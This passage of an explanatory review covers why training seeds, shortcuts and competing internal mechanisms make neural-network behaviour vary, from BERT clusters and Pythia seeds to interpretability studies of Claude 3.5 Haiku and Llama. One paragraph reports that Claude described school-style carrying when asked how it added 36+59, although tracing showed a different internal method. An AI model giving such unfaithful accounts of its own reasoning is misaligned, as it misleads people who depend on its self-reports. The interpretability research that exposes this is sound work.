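The smaller cluster behaved as if sentences were unordered collections of words. The larger one responded to sentence structure, but this led it to a different shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a true sentence as also true. Under this shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. The copies that avoided this error tended to be in the smaller cluster, so neither cluster was more robust in every respect.

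Judging by the averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues report, cluster membership accounts for about 30% of the variance in the word-overlap scores, and the rest is variation within the clusters. They also found two clusters among 100 copies of BERT trained to recognise paraphrased questions, but those clusters' average scores on a test with rearranged words were close, at 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1.

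Despite the barrier on the straight line between the two clusters, Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. Training doesn't necessarily follow such a path, though. On the paraphrase task, some copies near the edge of the shortcut cluster moved towards the other cluster late in training, but those near the shortcut cluster's centre became more firmly settled there.

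Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found the same pattern in image networks. They trained some networks on photographs with an added box whose position indicated the label, and others on photographs without it. The first group relied on the box and the second on the object. Curved low-loss paths connected networks from the two groups, but loss rose along the straight line between them.

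Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of weights without changing what it computes, so two equivalent networks can appear to have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues allowed for this and still found barriers. They argue that such a barrier means the networks rely on different features of the input, though networks without a barrier between them may also rely on different features.

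Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer than BERT, and these copies did better on HANS. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when they trained the new final layer first and the other layers afterwards. A better starting point may therefore make the outcome less dependent on the seed.

### Sudden gains as a change in odds

Researchers usually train one network at each size, so random variation between runs can look like an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined this by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds.

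In one task, the researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks could handle the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few scored in between.

As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of networks scoring above 20% and the average score of those networks mostly rose gradually. A single run at each size will usually resemble the most common result, so it can show a sudden gain when only the odds of success have changed.

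Suppose that a network either learns a skill completely or fails, and that the chance of success is 10% for a small network, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line, from 10% to 50% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network of each size would instead see one of these patterns:

| What the three runs seem to show | Probability |
|---|---|
| The skill appears suddenly at the medium size | 40.5% |
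| The skill appears suddenly at the large size | 40.5% |
| Size makes no difference, because all three runs succeed or all three fail | 9% |
| A larger network does worse than a smaller one | 10% |

The chance of seeing a clean threshold that doesn't exist is 81%. If two research teams each see one, they have an even chance of disagreeing about where it is.

A skill can also have a real size threshold. In the addition task, no network succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the skill. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate it.

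The two groups might be an artefact of scoring, because an answer with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured each network's loss on the digit it predicted worst in each answer. This score has no cut-off between right and wrong, but the networks still formed two groups.

Changes in the odds that a training run succeeds can also produce inverse scaling, where larger models perform worse. In a task where networks had to count from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful networks improved steadily with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of networks succeeded.

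### When size doesn't settle the rule

Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments tested which of two rules networks learn, rather than whether they learn a skill at all. Networks had to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. In every training example, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the training data fit both rules.

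"My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is a conflict example. The grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network scores 100% on such examples if it always uses the grammatical rule and 0% if it always uses the first-verb rule.

The training data also included statements that the networks only had to copy. In the runs that compared network sizes, 90% of these statements had a nested structure that encourages the grammatical rule. The researchers trained 80 networks of each size. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they used neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

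The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which rule. Averaged together, the six-layer networks would seem to apply the right rule often and sometimes make mistakes, but few individual networks behaved that way.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of openly released language models. Repeating the pretraining would have cost too much, so they reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions.

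With 10% exam questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. This shows that the odds can change with size in a real language model, but mainly the odds of relearning an answer format. It provides little evidence about which mechanism a model uses to work out the answers.

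### Ten seeds of Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released saved copies from throughout training. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten seeds per size.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds at each of these sizes to find when particular skills appear. One test showed the model the numbers from 1 to 9, then the numbers from 1 to 8, and checked whether it predicted 9 next. Other tests included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people was receiving something.

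Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated sequence, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the saved copies just before and just after each jump. An attention head's *attention pattern* records how strongly it draws on each earlier position in the text. They took the patterns from the later copy and inserted them into the earlier one, as follows:

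1. Run the later copy on the test prompt and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the earlier copy on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Select the 16 heads with the largest effect, leaving out those that had merely shifted attention to the first position.
4. Replace the patterns of all the selected heads together.

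This recovered most of the improvement before the model had learned the skill by itself. In the repeated-number test, one of the important heads attended to the previous number and another attended to the matching place in the first sequence. The earlier copy must already have contained much of what it needed to produce the answer, but its heads weren't yet attending to the right places.

The evidence is strongest for individual prompts. Different prompts for the same skill could start working at different times, and the important heads overlapped only partly between prompts, though more than chance would predict. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that the skills are elementary and the models are small.

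These results show that the seed can determine whether a mechanism is present at a given point in training. They don't show that the seed can determine whether a network ends up with a robust or a non-robust mechanism, because the tests had no conflict examples.

Average scores hide much of the variation between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But when they compared the answers chosen by models with different seeds, agreement was only about 0.5 by the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing on hard questions, so it isn't direct evidence of different mechanisms.

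### Training data that fit two rules

In language tasks, it is hard to be sure that two rules fit the training data equally well. An informal experiment, published as a forum post, avoided this problem by using operation tables, which give the result of combining any two elements, as a multiplication table does for numbers.

The researchers constructed two operations on the same 120 elements. One combined rearrangements of five items, as in some of the early grokking experiments. The two operations gave the same result for 55% of the pairs, and the researchers trained only on those pairs, so both operations fit every training example.

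They trained 100 networks with different starting weights. About 4% learned the first rule and 6% the second, while the other 90% fitted the training pairs without learning either. Of 10,000 networks trained on a smaller version with 24 elements, 6.5% learned one rule, 0.5% the other and 93% neither. The seed therefore determined the outcome of each run, but in the smaller version networks were much more likely to learn one rule than the other.

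To see whether training favours simpler solutions, the researchers compared the networks' final training loss, the size of their weights and their *local learning coefficient*. This coefficient measures complexity and is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss much. Networks that learned the more common rule tended to be lower on all three measures. Those that learned the rarer rule tended to have higher loss and complexity, though still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither rule.

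Across the finished networks, training loss and complexity were closely correlated. The researchers hadn't expected this and had no good explanation for it, but they suspect it is peculiar to small networks trained on this kind of table. Because of this correlation, the experiment can't show whether one rule was more common because its circuit needs smaller weights or because it is simpler by this measure of complexity. Many networks also had low loss and low complexity without having learned either rule, perhaps because they had found a third one.

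Each update used all the training data, so the starting weights were the only source of randomness. When the researchers slightly altered the weights partway through training, early changes could affect which rule the network learned, but later changes usually could not, even when the network's answers on new pairs didn't yet show which rule it would learn.

Whether a network ended up with the rule also depended on its earlier training. The researchers trained some networks on a random sample of the first table until they had learned its rule, then continued training them on only the shared pairs. Just 7% of these networks partly lost the rule, although very few networks trained only on the shared pairs had learned it.

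### What a single model can show

A study of one network can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. If a mechanism appears in 10% of runs, a study of one run has a 90% chance of missing it, and a study of ten runs has a 35% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Comparisons between training methods have the same weakness. The word-overlap scores of the 100 BERT copies had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen copies would differ by about 14 points on average. A researcher who trained one model with each of two equally good methods could easily mistake a difference of that size for a gain in robustness.

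Some findings do hold up across seeds. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main networks added numbers by the same algorithm. But only some of Varma and colleagues' networks semi-grokked when trained near the critical dataset size. Researchers have to repeat training with different seeds to find out whether a result is consistent.

Even if nine out of ten training runs produce a model that relies on the core feature, a developer still needs to use conflict examples to test the particular model they release, because it could be the tenth.

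### Does the seed matter in the largest models?

Nobody knows how much the seed affects which mechanism the most capable language models use, because training many full copies is too expensive. The largest models in van der Wal and colleagues' list of repeated runs are ten 7-billion-parameter copies of Llama-2, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 and did not release. Zhao and colleagues cite Madaan and colleagues' work as evidence that performance under changed conditions can vary between runs even in larger models.

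Results from smaller models are mixed on whether scale makes training runs more alike. Larger Pythia models acquired skills more reliably, and runs of the larger Qwen2.5 model no longer split into two groups. But in the question task, the six-layer networks split between two rules, while the three-layer networks did not.

Fine-tuning can also become less repeatable as models get larger. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation that comes from the particular examples in the test set, the paper estimates standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08, a tenfold difference. This difference may come from runs in which fine-tuning went badly rather than from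 runs learning different mechanisms.

To test part of the question without repeating pretraining, developers could fine-tune one large pretrained model many times with different seeds, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, and compare the copies on conflict examples. This would measure the variation that fine-tuning adds, but not any variation from pretraining.

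## Do language models use several mechanisms for the same answer?

Many of the networks described so far were small, and researchers often designed the task so that two different rules would fit it. Language models learn from ordinary text, and nobody decides in advance which mechanisms they should contain. Researchers look for those mechanisms by changing part of a trained model's computation and checking how the answer changes.

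Such experiments have often found several mechanisms behind one answer, but the mechanisms aren't always alternatives. Two mechanisms are *rivals* if each can produce a complete answer, like the bird rule and the background rule in Waterbirds. They are *partial* if each only narrows down the possible answers, so that the network needs both. One mechanism can also *depend* on another by using its output. Removing a mechanism should have a different effect in each case:

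| Relation | Expected effect of removing one mechanism |
|---|---|
| Rival | The network gives the other mechanism's answer, which may be the same |
| Partial | The answer is wrong in a particular way, because one clue is missing |
| Dependent | Removing the first mechanism disables the second as well |

Real results can be less clear, partly because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

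### Adding 36 and 59

One of the most detailed examples is a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the following method:

1. Build a more readable copy of the model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the copy replaces them with 30 million features (in the interpretability sense), many of which respond to one recognisable idea.
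2. For a given prompt, trace which features influence one another and the answer.
3. Group features with similar meanings, and predict what would happen if a group were weaker or stronger.
4. Make that change in the original model and compare the result with the prediction.

Researchers found that a language model uses two main paths to compute 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses the exact last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that the answer ends in 5.

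The model identifies 95 as the answer by combining the two paths, neither of which contains the answer alone. The table illustrates this with invented scores, added together as the model would add logits.

| Possible answer | Rough-size path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 98 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate picks out the right one as long as it is less than 5 away from the true sum, and here it is 3 away.

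Each of these mechanisms produces only part of the answer, so changing one should change only that part. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal publishes one volume a year, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. The features that add a final 6 to a final 9 were active here too. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it became 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

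The researchers also asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. It described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do them.

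### A bag of heuristics

Describing two paths is a simplification, because each path consists of many smaller rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined these rules neuron by neuron in four openly released models, mainly Llama3-8B (8 billion parameters), using short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

To find the circuit, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the second half of the network computed the answer. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. It needed only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

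Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each neuron whose rule applies to 226 − 68 slightly raises the logit of 158, and these small increases add up. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

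They tested this account by removing neurons in two ways. When they removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. When they removed, for each problem, neurons from several of the rules that applied to it, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

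We would expect this of partial mechanisms. When one rule is removed, the others are often enough to produce the answer, but when several are removed, no complete mechanism replaces them. If the model also had a standard method of addition in a separate set of neurons, it should have kept some of its accuracy. The test can't exclude a method that uses the same neurons as the rules.

The bag of heuristics is more robust than a table of stored answers, since a rule about even numbers also applies to sums that the model has never seen. But Llama3-8B gets some problems wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that it solved with 50 that it didn't, and found that more rules applied to the unsolved ones on average. On the unsolved problems, the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, either because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or because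 neurons raised the correct answer's logit too little.

These rules also developed differently from the mechanisms in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the end of training. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. The final set of rules built up gradually, and in earlier copies, neurons that kept the same rules to the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. The comparison can't show what the model did before step 23,000.

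The distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is not sharp. Like the heuristics in Llama3-8B, the grokked circuit for addition modulo 113 adds up partial evidence for the answer, with one piece from each of its five frequencies. All five pieces follow one formula that covers every pair of numbers, whereas the rules in Llama3-8B cover different cases and miss some.

Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

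### From Dallas to Austin

Language models can also use several mechanisms to answer factual questions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by memorising it from a similar sentence in its training data.

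They found evidence that the model does both. To test the two-step route, they changed one group of features at a time:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the features for "Dallas" | Features for "Texas" weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace the features for "Texas" with those for "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

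The last result is the most informative because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so any direct association between Dallas and Austin should still have favoured Austin. The experiment in effect created a conflict example inside the model, and the answer followed the two-step route.

The swap shows that the middle step can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some swaps needed stronger activation than others, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. Activating one route strongly enough could hide a substantial contribution from the other.

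Unlike the two paths for addition, these routes compete to determine the answer, though they normally agree. If Texas moved its capital and developers trained the model on that one fact, the two-step route would answer the Dallas question with the new capital, while the memorised answer would still be Austin. Small transformers can learn two-step reasoning by grokking, but nobody has shown that Claude learned it this way.

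In one medical example, a competing mechanism was active but did not determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, but so were features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders.

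These examples show that one model can have several routes to the same answer, but not how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes. The readable copy also reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one word to another.

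### Stored facts against the prompt

A prompt can create a conflict by contradicting what the model has learned, so researchers don't always have to create one inside the model. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple" by recalling the fact, or with "Google" by copying the earlier sentence. The two mechanisms compete because each gives a complete answer.

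The copied answer beat the stored one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters. To see where this happened, Ortu and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. Both answers' logits rose from layer to layer, and the copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth of the twelve layers. Attention heads contributed more to its lead than the rest of each layer.

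Surprisingly, the heads that favoured the stored fact drew on the word "Google", just as the copying heads did, but they lowered its logit instead of raising the logit of "Apple". The model therefore answered "Apple" mainly when something suppressed "Google".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Google" has a logit of 16 and "Apple" has 14, and that one head is lowering "Google" by 1. If researchers make that head draw five times as strongly on the word "Google", it lowers the logit by 5 instead of 1. "Google" falls to 12, so "Apple" now has the higher logit, although recall of the fact is no stronger. Ortu and colleagues changed a few attention values in this way and report that it substantially strengthened the factual answer.

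Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small gave the correct fact as its first choice for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew. Since the model wouldn't have given the correct fact for nearly half of the prompts anyway, the 96% figure overstates how often copying overrides reliable recall.

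After correcting the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and mostly confirmed them in Pythia-6.9B. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, one head contributed strongly to the copied answer while support for the fact was spread over several heads, and heads were much less specialised overall. A few heads may therefore control the outcome in some models but not in others.

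To test what the copying mechanism responds to, they also replaced the repeated sentence in some prompts with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The logit of the false answer fell markedly. This fits their suspicion that the models were mostly completing a repeated sentence rather than treating the word "Redefine" as an instruction to accept a new fact.

The subject of the prompt also mattered. Strengthening the selected heads didn't work on subjects that were rare in the original GPT-2 prompts, more than half of which were about vehicles or computers. In some categories, the product's name already contained the correct answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". The intervention may therefore depend partly on accidental features of the prompts.

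### A robust mechanism built on a shortcut

In the grokking experiments, the generalising circuit largely replaced the memorising one. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on the conflict examples in HANS. Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, while accuracy on some kinds of conflict example rose much later. This resembles grokking, so they looked for two competing subnetworks.

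They searched for small subnetworks that behaved like the full model on ordinary examples. The search could remove attention heads and replace each one with its average activity. They ran it 12 times with different random seeds at each target size:

- With half of the model's components removed, all the subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. But on conflict examples such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.
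- With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got about 75% of MNLI right, compared with 83.3% for the full model. They failed almost completely on the conflict examples.

One trained model therefore contained subnetworks that generalised to very different degrees, but nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all of them, even those that relied entirely on shortcuts. By chance, the subnetworks would have practically no heads in common. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks from just before the model began to generalise. Four of them link words that occur in both sentences, the information a word-overlap shortcut needs.

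Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing these heads made the model less robust. If the heads belonged only to the shortcut, removing them should have made it more robust. The table shows the results of removing three of the nine heads, separately and together. In the last column, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
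|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing all three together lowered the score on the conflict examples by 83 points, slightly more than the 76-point total from removing each one separately. It lowered the MNLI score by only 3 points. The more robust behaviour thus depended on the heads that detect word overlap. This makes sense because a model must detect that two sentences share words before it can check whether those words play different roles.

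The researchers call these nine heads the *heuristic core*. They conclude that the model learns to generalise by adding heads that use the core's output, not by switching to a separate circuit. The smallest subnetwork that matched the model's accuracy on conflict examples grew as the model began to generalise, which supports this conclusion. In Merrill and colleagues' grokking experiments, the equivalent subnetwork instead shrank to a few neurons.

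The shortcut and the more robust behaviour may still compete a little. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed one core head in layer 10, accuracy on the "if" examples rose from 33.0% to 41.1%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.8 points. This head seems to promote the shortcut and contribute little to the more robust behaviour.

Pruning can also create behaviour that the full model never shows. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing whole heads rather than individual weights, but finding a subnetwork that relies on a shortcut still doesn't prove that the full model contained that shortcut as a working unit. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they leave the rest of the model in place. The results were similar in RoBERTa and, with some differences, in GPT-2. The researchers warn that models with more than about 7 billion parameters may learn to generalise differently.

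### The parallel-mechanisms argument

Some philosophers see these findings as evidence about whether language models understand anything. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that models have a form of understanding, but one very unlike ours, because they normally solve a problem with many different mechanisms in parallel. Their argument runs as follows:

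1. Philosophers have long held that the deepest understanding is simple, in that it explains many facts by a few principles.
2. Language models often rely on a large number of crude rules, so by this standard their understanding is poor.
3. But people need simple principles because they can't keep a thousand separate rules in mind at once. A language model can apply thousands at the same time.
4. Simplicity may therefore be a requirement for human understanding only, and its absence doesn't show that a model understands nothing.

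They suggest that the design of transformers encourages this. Each layer has many attention heads and thousands of neurons working in parallel, and training does little to favor one elegant rule over many crude ones that predict equally well.

Beckmann and Queloz cite two views that oppose their own. Mitchell (2025) suggests that reliance on a bag of heuristics counts against saying that a model understands. Kumar and colleagues (2025), not the group that studied lazy and rich training, argue that disorderly internal mechanisms limit a model's ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning. They think training towards a single narrow objective is part of the cause, and that more open-ended learning would produce more unified mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz reply that weight decay seems to encourage grokking even with a narrow objective.

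The third step is the weakest. A language model doesn't have human working memory, but its capacity is still limited. Every stored rule uses some of that capacity, as memorised answers seem to have done in Huang and colleagues' networks. So a model may also benefit from simple principles, though perhaps less than a person does.

There is also little evidence that parallel mechanisms are the norm. The evidence comes largely from selected examples in a few models, none newer than 2024. The heuristic core doesn't fit the description of parallel mechanisms well either, since its heads pass their results to other heads.

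Robustness depends less on how many rules a model uses than on whether those rules together cover new cases. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed to suit the altered board. Yet according to a preliminary analysis that Beckmann and Queloz cite, it relies on many local rules, some of which apply only after a move to one particular square. Nikankin and colleagues note that such rules can be enough for a board game, where the possible situations are limited. A similar collection is unlikely to cover all of arithmetic.

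A model can have a robust mechanism and still give the wrong answer if rival mechanisms outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example from two 2025 studies of logical arguments, by Kim and colleagues and by Valentino and colleagues. These researchers identified a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content often outweigh it. The model readily accepts that all apples are fruits if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises, for example that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

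## What can behaviour show about the mechanism behind it?

A behavioural test can distinguish two mechanisms only if they give different answers on the test inputs, so Waterbirds images whose background matches the bird can't show whether a network relies on the bird or the background.

Conflict examples give better evidence of which mechanism a network relies on. Suppose that on these images a network that relies on the bird is right 90% of the time and one that relies on the background is right 10% of the time. A single right answer then multiplies the odds that the network relies on the bird rather than the background by nine. The network may still have learned the other mechanism, even if it has less influence on its answers.

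### Three explanations for a score of 70%

Many networks score somewhere between the extremes. If a network classifies 700 of 1,000 conflict images correctly, at least three explanations are possible:

- **Balance:** both mechanisms contribute to every answer, and the bird usually outweighs the background by a little.
- **Division:** the bird determines the answer on some kinds of image, and the background determines it on others.
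- **Third rule:** the network relies on something else, such as the brightness of the photograph, which happens to indicate the right answer on 70% of these images.

The table compares three imaginary networks, one for each explanation. In the balance network, the correct answer's logit lead is normally distributed with mean 0.52 and standard deviation 1, so it is positive on 70% of the images. In the division network, the lead is +5 on 700 close-ups and −5 on 300 distant shots. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean that researchers edited the background to change its contribution to the lead by 1.

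| Test | Balance | Division | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conflict images | 70% right | 70% right | 70% right |
| Weaker background | 94% right | 70% right | 70% right |
| Stronger background | 32% right | 70% right | 70% right |
| Close-ups only | 70% right | 100% right | 70% right |
| Distant shots only | 70% right | 0% right | 70% right |
| Bird replaced with one of the other class | 70% of answers change | 70% of answers change | No answers change |

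Changing the background's strength identifies the balance network, sorting the images identifies the division network, and replacing the bird identifies the network with a third rule.

Real results will be less clear. A close-up also gives the network a stronger signal from the bird, so a balance can look partly like a division. Sorting works only if researchers think of the right categories, and editing the background may also change the brightness.

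Language models usually choose each word at random, according to its probability, so a score of 70% could mean that the model gets every prompt right 70% of the time, or that it always gets the same 70% of prompts right and the rest wrong. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running each prompt many times.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found signs that Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter language model, uses different mechanisms for different addition problems. Sun sorted the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, then measured how much each connection in the model mattered for each type. The types fell into about five families, such as problems with numbers of equal length and problems where the first number was longer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%, even though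 order doesn't affect a sum.

The number of families depends on how similar two types must be to be grouped together. With a looser standard, all 64 types formed a single family, and with a very strict one, each type formed its own. The result shows that the model processes sums of different lengths differently, but not that it has exactly five mechanisms.

### What the training data leave open

The result of a conflict test is about the network tested and may not carry over to another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Researchers can't tell from ordinary test scores which of these models the procedure has produced.

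One of the paper's examples is a simple epidemic model in which the infection rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious are both unknown. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only this difference. The table shows two epidemics that start the same way, with peaks calculated from the paper's equations.

| Infection rate β | Days infectious D | Early growth rate | Share of population infected at the peak |
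|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 | 15% |

More early data of the same kind would not tell a forecaster which epidemic is under way.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

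They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. To measure each model's reliance on gender stereotypes, they compared its ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings when "man" replaced "woman". They then correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, though all did about equally well on the task.

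Variation between copies is also a clue to why a model uses a shortcut. If the shortcut is the best way to fit the training data, we would expect every copy to rely on it to a similar degree. If reliance varies widely while ordinary accuracy stays the same, the training data probably didn't determine how much a model would rely on the shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that results on such tests are "statements about individual model checkpoints", not about a design or training method. A model that passes one test may fail another. Among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scores on HANS were almost unrelated to scores on tests with spelling errors, negation or numerical reasoning.

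### When the new test contains the old shortcut

Researchers often test robustness on *out-of-distribution* data, which comes from a different source than the training data. But a new source doesn't necessarily provide conflict examples, because the shortcut may work there too.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. They measured how much the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they calculated the relative drop in accuracy between SQuAD questions that the shortcut could answer and those that it couldn't. For example, a fall from 90% to 81% is a relative drop of 10%.

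They then ranked the models by this drop and by accuracy on several datasets. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Test dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
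| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

A value of 0.09 means that the two rankings put only about 55% of pairs of models in the same order, barely better than chance. For the ordinary SQuAD test, the figure is about 85%. Two of the five out-of-distribution tests were therefore much worse at revealing shortcuts than the ordinary test they were meant to improve on. (The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA, which doesn't affect this comparison.)

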